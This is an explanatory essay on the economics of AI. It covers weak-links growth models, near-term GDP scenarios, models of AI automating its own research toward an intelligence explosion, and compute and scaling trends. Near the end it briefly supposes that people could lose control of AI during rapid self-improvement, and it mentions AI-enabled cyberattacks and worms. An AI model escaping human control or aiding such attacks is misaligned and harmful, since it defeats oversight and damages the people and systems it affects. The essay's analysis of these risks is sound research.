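Acemoglu's formula gives a low estimate when AI affects few tasks. A separate argument gives a low estimate even when AI does a great many tasks perfectly and at no cost, because the tasks that cannot yet be automated, called weak links, limit output however cheap the other tasks become. Economists often illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal.

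How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which measures how readily the economy shifts towards a task that has become cheaper. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper than the rest, people use only about 5 percent more of it, so its share of total spending falls. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

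Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while output of all the others stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP, then

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinite software multiplies GDP by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI automating half of all paid labour. They use this half as a stand-in for cognitive work, and it accounts for about a third of GDP.

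| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite productivity in a third of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another version of the calculation, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2. The lower elasticity happens to offset the effect of the larger share of automated work.

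In these figures, "infinite software" means an unlimited amount of the work that software does now. If cheap software also takes over bookkeeping or logistics, then s is larger than 2 percent, and much of the economic case for AI is that it will take over such work.

The calculation also leaves idle the people and machines that did the automated work. This hardly matters for software, but it matters a great deal for a third of the economy, because if all those resources moved into the remaining work without loss, output there would rise by half. With σ at 0.3, GDP would then rise by 78 percent instead of 19. Real workers would not move so easily, so under these assumptions the GDP gain would be somewhere between the two figures.

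The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. As Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computing has become vastly cheaper, but information technology still accounts for less than 5 percent of US income, and US output per head has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it had since 1870.

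This history is evidence of weak links for machines that need a person to direct them. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person decides which matrix to invert. An AI system that also made the decision would remove that weak link, and we can't tell from the record of ordinary computers how often this will happen. Direct estimates of σ are also inconclusive. Korinek and Jones's group report values from below 1 to above 1, and the 0.5 that they use goes back to a study of just three broad groups of occupations.

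### Slow acceleration in the simulations

Automation has contributed so much to past growth because it kept spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving, TFP would have grown 87 percent less between then and 2023.

Their simulation of the future therefore lets automation spread. Research produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output funds further research. Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in a version fitted to US private business since 1950, and 9.5 points faster in one fitted to the computer industry.

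With the private-business figures, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. With the computer-industry figures, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies, but it shows how fast growth has become by then. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives a faster version of this case, with growth of 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040.

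Jones and Tonetti ran the private-business version under three assumptions about automation. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, slows down if 3 percent of tasks are always left to people, and heads towards 19 percent a year if the human share keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so even decades of ordinary growth would give almost no information about which one the economy was on.

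Much depends on how fast automation has spread, and nobody has good records of that. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how many firms had automated them in each period. They call this measurement heroic. If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. An earlier version of the work, which Balsinde summarised in *Past Automation and Future AI*, put the lead at about 5 points.

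Critics mostly accept the weak-links argument but dispute how quickly automation will remove the weak links. The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects machines to do whichever of these the economy needs by about 2030, and general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the same time. On this view, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks no longer matters once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy.

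Jones and Tonetti's data cannot refute this prediction, because the series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. But the prediction has a weakness of its own, which is that its evidence comes from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, and Bayesian Investor simply expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) finds the model sound as an account of the past but proposes several changes for predicting the future. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, a task that held back the whole economy would be extremely profitable to automate, so inventors would concentrate on it. The model also has no separate category for ideas that improve AI itself, or for digital workers that firms can add faster than the population grows. Accounting for any of these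 would speed up growth, though nobody can tell by how much without building the revised model. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in a different model, growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, so weak links do not guarantee a slow start.

### Slow benefits and fast harms

Jones concludes that weak links slow AI's benefits and may speed up its harms. This makes low growth estimates harder to call cautious. If every link in a chain is essential, strengthening one achieves little, but breaking one can be disastrous. For instance, an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, but a criminal might use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

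Jones and Tonetti's production function shows how lopsided this can be. The table applies it to software at 2 percent of GDP, with everything else unchanged:

| Change in the output of software | Effect on GDP if σ = 0.5 | Effect on GDP if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | +2% | +0.9% |
| Down by half | −2% | −3.3% |
| Down by 90% | −15% | −51% |

The losses in the last row are exaggerated, since people would work around the damage and most attacks last days rather than a year. But a lower elasticity still reduces the gain from AI and increases the loss from sabotage, so a forecaster who lowers σ to get a more cautious growth figure is also assuming a more fragile economy.

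This supports Kokotajlo's argument that dangerous abilities may take effect sooner than profitable ones. In the summary, however, Balsinde sees hope in the long delay before growth explodes, because it may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the existential risk from AI. By Jones's own reasoning, though, the harms may come before the growth, in which case the delay would not provide that time.

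Jones has also estimated how much it would be worth paying to avoid the danger. If people value a life at 10 million dollars, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each of them, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For a risk spread over two decades, that comes to about 5 percent of GDP every year. Jones notes that this figure doesn't account for how well the spending would work. It is still larger than AI's entire contribution in the slow simulation, where AI raises output in 2040 by only about 4 percent.

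### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also worked with Korinek and others on the most detailed recent model of AI's near-term effects, which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published in September 2026. They start from the same task-based formula but let its inputs grow. They assume that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of the work in those tasks. Their scenarios differ in how far these two shares rise by the start of 2030.

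| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
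| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of all work (0.30 × 0.40). The gain on that work is 0.45 in logarithms, so the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent. The exact solution is 2.9 percent, and faster research raises it to 3.1 percent. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5, so weak links limit the gain, though less than in Jones and Tonetti's work.

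GDP rises much further than TFP because automated work needs computers and other capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which accounts for about 5 of the 8.3 points of extra GDP. The result therefore depends on how willingly people invest. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21 percent higher instead of 32 if investors respond weakly to higher returns, and 43 percent higher if they supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return. Korinek and colleagues leave out business cycles and disruption in financial markets, which are the most obvious things that could stop the investment.

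Workers fare worse than one would expect from the output figures. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations. People who lose cognitive jobs have to search for work elsewhere, and wages in those occupations fall slowly. In the extreme scenario, almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. Total labour income is nearly what it would have been without AI, so owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. The model leaves out politics. The 32 percent depends on governments not intervening in such an economy for several years, and it is unclear whether they would hold back that long.

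Faster research adds surprisingly little in the model. Research spending is a share of GDP, so an economy that is a third richer spends about a third more on research, but new ideas take decades to build up. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in the extreme scenario than without AI. Better ideas also don't make AI more capable. Korinek and colleagues include self-improvement only through the assumed productivity gains, so someone who expects AI to speed up AI research has to add that effect to those assumptions.

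The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model covers only cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues do not allow for rapid progress in robots, and they consider that omission harder to defend over a longer period. The short horizon also makes the model less useful for studying an interruption. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so if catastrophe or government restriction ended stable deployment that year, the extreme scenario would have produced little more output by then than the modest one, even though its AI would have been improving much faster.

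### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas come at the problem from the other end and ask what would have to be true for growth to reach double digits within 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas list five conditions and argue that all of them must hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
3. Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
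4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The condition about spending restates the weak-links argument. Suppose σ is 0.5 and automated goods make up 30 percent of spending. If their price halves, their share drops to about 23 percent, so halving the price again does less for the economy. A larger share of spending then goes to whatever is still scarce, including jobs too messy to automate, services that people want from other people, and physical inputs such as land. Growth depends increasingly on those things.

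Demand for the extra output is less certain than textbook models suggest. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, for example, cognitive workers' total wages are 31 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Owners of capital would have to spend or invest what these workers no longer can. The scenario assumes that the economy uses its productive capacity whether or not they do, because weak demand cannot reduce output in the model.

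A list of necessary conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five independent conditions with a 70 percent chance each would all hold only 17 percent of the time. But these five are closely connected, since AI able to automate research would also automate much else, and success in one would make the others more likely. A short burst of growth also doesn't strictly require all five. The extreme Anthropic scenario reaches 15 percent growth in 2030 with only a tiny contribution from faster research, although its assumed gains could include some self-improvement. Moll and Imas have a stronger case against sustained double-digit growth. They are confident enough to have publicised a bet against US growth per head of 15 percent in any year through 2033.

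Slow automation or weak demand would reduce growth from double digits to something like the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. But a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could push growth below zero, so both the baseline and the double-digit figure depend on avoiding such an attack.

Existing estimates suggest that ordinary cyber losses are small compared with the larger gains AI might bring, but similar in size to the modest ones. In Baksy and Caratelli's economic model, cyber risk makes total output 1.7 percent lower than it would be without that risk. The modest Anthropic scenario adds 1.6 percent, so AI could cancel most or all of that gain if it doubled the cost of cyber risk.

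GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small group of experts about programs that spread by themselves between computers. When the experts assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose to tens of billions. That is less than 0.1% of world output and would barely change a growth forecast. The risk that matters for the forecast is a much rarer attack that shuts down something essential, such as payments or electricity, for weeks.

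### Whether the low figures are floors

None of these figures is a strict floor, though Acemoglu's 0.66 percent comes closest. The gain should be at least roughly that large if firms keep the tools they already have, find them as useful as they were in the early studies, and suffer no new harm from them. Further progress would add to the gain under these conditions, but they leave out the possibility that the same progress ends the period of normal deployment.

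Korinek and colleagues give a lower bound for AI's effect on innovation, but the GDP estimate in their modest scenario is not a lower bound, because the model omits forces that could push GDP in either direction. Including progress in robots would raise the estimate, while including catastrophic risk and financial disruption would lower it. Nobody can say whether the estimate is too high or too low overall without estimating these forces, and the low estimates were attractive partly because they didn't require that work.

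A small chance of disaster can also cancel out a modest expected gain. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance of the modest scenario and a 5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves 2030 output 30 percent lower than it would have been without AI. The expected gain is then almost zero. The forecast of 1.6 percent would still be correct, but only as an estimate conditional on avoiding the disaster.

In their baseline, Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. But Jones considers it possible that great inventions such as electricity and computers kept growth at 2 percent, and that AI will merely do the same for a while longer. In that case, AI could have a large effect without visibly raising growth, and the economy would grow more slowly than the old trend if it lost access to AI.

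The estimates also depend on stability lasting for very different lengths of time. The Anthropic scenarios require it until 2030, and Acemoglu's figure requires it for about ten years. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation makes the boldest assumption about stability, although its annual growth rates look the most cautious. Its 13 percent gain takes more than three decades, during which machines become steadily more capable and nothing interrupts their use.

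## Growth models in which AI automates research

AI companies already use AI for some of their own research. If better AI speeds up the research that produces its successor, progress could feed on itself, a possibility that the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965. Economists have since built growth models of this feedback. These models are also relevant to how long a stable deployment period could last, because people have less time to react when AI improves faster. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the feedback would probably speed up dangerous capabilities relative to safety research and public deliberation. Each new AI model would also differ more from the one before it, so society would have fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do.

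### Self-improvement in one equation

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. A very simple model of its improvement is

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where dS/dt is the speed at which S rises. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β), so β determines what happens to growth as software gets better. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find and growth slows down. If β is zero, the growth rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If β is negative, the growth rate keeps rising and S becomes infinite at a finite date, called a singularity. The table starts S at 1 in each case.

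| | Time 1 | Time 1.5 | Time 1.9 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| β = 0 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| β = −0.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. The usual view is that the equation might describe a long stretch of progress well and then fail before the singularity.

In most fields β is positive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI could supply that effort itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Once AI does all the software research, research effort rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

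dS/dt = S × S^(1−β_S) = S^(2−β_S)

Here β_S measures how quickly software ideas get harder to find when research effort stays the same. Growth speeds up if β_S is below 1, or equivalently if the return to software research, 1/β_S, is above 1. A return of 1 means software efficiency doubles each time cumulative software research doubles.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to an economy in which several kinds of research help one another and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth keeps accelerating if

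f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- f_Y is the share of the work in producing goods and services that AI does.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares that AI does of research on software, on computer hardware and on all other technology.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in those three kinds of research.
- α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labour's share, which is about 0.6.

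The condition is easiest to understand by tracing what follows from a 1 percent increase in the AI workforce. That workforce grows when software or chips improve, or when higher output pays for more chips. If AI does all the software research and β_S is 1, a 1 percent larger AI workforce eventually makes software 1 percent better, which enlarges the workforce by another 1 percent. The other terms measure the same kind of return through hardware and output. If all the returns add up to more than 1 percent, each round of growth sets off a larger one.

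Davidson and his co-authors use values of about 1 for β_S, 0.2 for β_H and 3.1 for β_A:

| Work that AI does | Contribution if AI does all of it | Contribution if AI does 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hardware research | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Producing goods and services | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Fully automating software research and nothing else gives exactly 1, so software improves at a constant rate. Adding 5 percent automation in each of the other three rows gives 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or about 1.33, well past the threshold. When Davidson and colleagues simulated this case using recent trends in AI progress, they got a singularity within six years.

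Hardware accounts for three quarters of the extra 0.33. Hardware research has a return of 5 in the model because chips have improved so much relative to the research effort put into them. By the same formula, automating a little over 13 percent of the work in every row would also cross the threshold, with no field close to full automation. That result depends even more on chip research continuing to yield the same returns as in the past.

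### Crossing the threshold does not set a date

The condition tells us whether growth accelerates, but not when it becomes very fast. In the one-equation model, suppose the exponent on S is 1 + b, with b above zero. The time until the singularity is then

years = 1 ÷ (b × starting growth rate)

If b is 0.1 and software starts out improving at 10 percent a year, the singularity is a century away. If b is 0.5 and the starting rate is 50 percent, it is four years away. Both cases meet the condition for explosive growth. The six years in the simulation therefore depend on the assumed starting speeds as well as on the total of 1.33. They are also measured from a time when AI already does all software research, and the condition can't be used to predict when that time will come.

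Whatever the parameter values, the growth rate in this model is twice its initial level halfway to the singularity and four times that level three quarters of the way there. With b at 0.5, software is 4 times its original quality at the halfway point and 100 times nine tenths of the way there. If something interrupted progress halfway, the record up to then would look like a moderate acceleration.

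Ord also disputes the singularity itself. In the equations, every improvement helps research immediately, but AI companies need time to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls this time the generation time, and proves that a singularity requires it to fall towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the generation time has any lower limit above zero, there is no singularity, however large each improvement is.

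An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. If instead no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, and 512 times as fast a year later. There is no singularity in this case, but institutions would still have to cope with computers becoming 16 times as fast every year.

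Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a high constant rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise includes a delay before each gain speeds up research, and allows for some gains being lost during development. Ord's argument rules out a literal reading of "singularity within six years", but it gives little reason to expect the stable deployment period to last much longer. It also leaves open how capable AI would become, because S in these equations measures efficiency. A company with unlimited cheap AI labour might still lack AI that is good at work whose quality can't be checked automatically. However, Ord thinks the models may understate what self-improvement could do, because they leave out gains in intelligence.

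### Returns to software research

The value of β_S matters a great deal because full software automation alone is exactly at the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the return to software research and compares it with figures from Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column below adds the 0.33 that 5 percent automation elsewhere contributes.

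| Estimate | Evidence | Return to software research | Total with 5 percent automation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 1.16 (0.86 to 1.45) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 1.40 (0.78 to 2.85) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.53 (0.73 to 3.93) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 1.59 (1.06 to 2.42) |
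| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 2.22 (1.40 to 3.54) |

Davidson and his co-authors took their value of about 1 from the chess study, whose central estimate Tadepalli gives as 0.83. At 0.83, software research would slow down if it were fully automated and nothing else was. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, it would accelerate, because the return then needs to be only about 0.67. All the central estimates are above 0.67, but three of the five ranges extend below it. Chess programs are also weak evidence about systems that write code and design experiments.

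Researchers usually estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and both are hard to observe. Cunningham and his co-authors cite estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year and assume that research effort triples every year, which implies returns from 0.4 to 2.1. Research effort may now be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster and efficiency growth hasn't risen in proportion, the return is lower than estimates from older data. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how fast their efficiency improves and how they divide research spending between people and computers.

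Cunningham and colleagues also test whether today's AI is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that, with a return to research of 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent to sustain an acceleration.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham's group thinks even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Research also depends on computers,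 so making engineers four times as productive would speed it up by less than fourfold.

This is some evidence that AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration in mid-2026, but the margin is small. By the same formula, the threshold is about 42 percent if software efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, but about 7 percent if it improves tenfold, and the engineers' estimate would exceed that lower threshold. The benefit from each point is probably also rising, because better models can take over more of the research.

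### Computing power for experiments

Many experiments in AI research use a great deal of computing power, so multiplying the number of AI researchers might achieve little if the computing power available for experiments stays the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments, and software research can accelerate if returns are high enough. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power limits research effort. An explosion in software progress would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers would have set it off anyway, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

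The elasticity estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing power and labour good substitutes.

But a new training method may need testing on a model almost as large as the newest ones. Those models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was about zero. On that estimate, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up research.

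The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third as large as training computing. This constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second version is meant to study. Cunningham and his co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. They describe the earlier findings as inconclusive and propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

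AI might get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. Such a one-off gain speeds up research but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to change that condition.

Training may have a similar limit. Cunningham's group cites evidence that many algorithmic advances work mainly in large models, and illustrates an extreme case with the formula

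capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further adds nothing until the company gets more computers. The historical data would not reveal this limit, because A and T rose together.

If either limit is severe, acceleration has to come mainly from more and better chips. Davidson and colleagues allow for this, which is one reason why 5 percent automation outside software matters so much in their model. But chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so the acceleration would be slower and more visible than if it needed only software.

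### Research tasks that depend on one another

Weak links can slow research just as they slow the rest of the economy. Tadepalli studies this with a model that separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the useful work that AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks.

An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn new tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it cannot do still limit research. With an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise total research effort only about sixfold, and on 90 percent of them about 370-fold. If AI only learns new tasks, companies have to spread the same amount of AI labour across more of them. An explosion therefore requires a return above 1 on both kinds of progress.

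Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07, the figure in the earlier table. Of the 200,000 simulations that drew each uncertain input from a range, 49 percent produced an explosion. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result.

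The capability figure relies on strong assumptions about the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that research tasks vary in length like the 96 tasks in METR's test. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The true rate of automation could be much lower, because choosing a promising research question may take an expert only an afternoon and still be harder for an AI than a week of programming.

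The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. But it leaves out full automation too, and counts judgement better than that of the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency. Both of these choices make an explosion look harder. Davidson and his co-authors similarly find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

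Progress could also accelerate briefly and then stall. Cunningham's group considers a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of compute at first, reducing one's use to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. Some processes are also near a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AI research may go through several such spurts, so a few months of rapid gains would be weak evidence that an explosion had begun.

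### Why other models find little effect by 2030

Automating research adds almost nothing by 2030 in the Anthropic Institute model, where Korinek and colleagues don't let new ideas make AI itself more capable. This leaves out the software and hardware feedback in the explosive-growth condition. The feedback through other research is weak and would add only 0.54 to the condition even if AI did all of that research.

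Korinek also co-wrote the model that reaches a singularity within six years, so the two results don't come from opposing groups of economists. The Anthropic scenarios take the path of AI capability as an input, whereas the singularity model calculates it.

In Jones and Tonetti's slow private-business simulation, research improves the machines that do the research, but firms automate new tasks slowly. Much of the difference between this simulation and the explosive one therefore comes from the speed of automation.

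Explosive growth can still occur in models that include ordinary economic frictions. Epoch AI ran its GATE model of AI automation in a default version and in one where investors are uncertain and workers cannot change jobs freely. Epoch AI concluded that explosive growth could occur in more situations than it had thought, but acknowledged that no single model can include every bottleneck.

### Six years of working institutions

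The total of 1.33 depends on the assumptions that investment keeps up with output, that firms can build chip factories and data centres, and that companies are still allowed to use their best AI for research. Investors already have to trust that much of this will happen, because AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. Construction also faces local opposition, which Cunningham's group reports led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

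The feedback through software depends much less on the rest of the economy than the feedback through chips and output. Suppose a financial crisis stopped new investment and sales but left AI companies with their existing computers. The extra 0.33 from chips and output would disappear, leaving only the 1.00 from software. Software would then improve at a constant rate instead of accelerating, so AI could become steadily more capable inside companies while its economic benefits stalled.

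Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may first accelerate in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, and remain slow in the messier tasks that much of the economy depends on. If so, AI could improve itself rapidly while GDP grew at an ordinary rate, as Kokotajlo argued, even without a crisis.

A government could also end the acceleration deliberately. At Tadepalli's central estimate, reducing the return on efficiency by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent an explosion. Regulators would struggle to judge how large a reduction was needed, because the top of the estimated range is more than five times the bottom.

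These models leave out the possibility that people lose control of AI, although Cunningham's group expects a rapid acceleration to make that more likely by leaving less time for safeguards. The six-year simulation therefore estimates growth only for the case where people keep control. Most of that growth comes near the end, when AI is changing fastest and the assumption that institutions still work is hardest to defend.

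## Scaling laws and the growth of computing power

Models of self-improvement need starting values for how fast software and computing power are growing, and forecasters usually take these from past trends. They typically reason that spending on chips and data centres adds computing power (compute), which makes AI models better. Better models do more tasks, and customers pay for the work, which funds more spending. The evidence is good for the first steps and gets weaker for those closer to revenue.

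### From spending to computing power

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better chips explain only part of this growth, because performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. Companies have also bought far more chips and run them for longer, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year.

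The supply of chips has grown more slowly than training compute. The capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the supply only while each run gets longer or AI companies take a larger share of the world's chips. In a 2025 podcast by Sevilla and Edelman, both of Epoch AI, Edelman expected runs to stop getting longer once they reach about three to six months. Starting later gives a company better chips and algorithms, and training for too long delays its product. Edelman estimated that training compute would grow 2.5-fold to threefold a year without longer runs.

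The share of the world's chips that frontier labs can use also has a limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80 percent within five years. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require AI investment to more than double every year, even with better chips.

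Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud companies will spend 770 billion dollars on data centres and other capital in 2026, and over a trillion in 2027. If spending doubled every year from one trillion in 2027, it would reach 8 trillion in 2030 and 16 trillion in 2031. The world economy now produces somewhat more than 100 trillion dollars a year. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow this fast only if AI had by then greatly sped up economic growth.

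Builders also face physical limits. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. The agency also found that developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more projects than the grids there can now support.

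Counting chips can understate how much AI a company can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### From computing power to better models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law is a measured relation between this loss and the model's size, data and compute. A simple version is

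loss = E + a ÷ C^b

where C is training compute, E is the unpredictability that no model could remove, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.70, the rest of the loss is 0.25, and b is 0.15. Ten times as much compute then reduces the loss from 1.95 to 1.88, the next tenfold increase reduces it to 1.83, and the one after that to 1.79. Progress is steady, but each step costs ten times as much as the last and achieves less.

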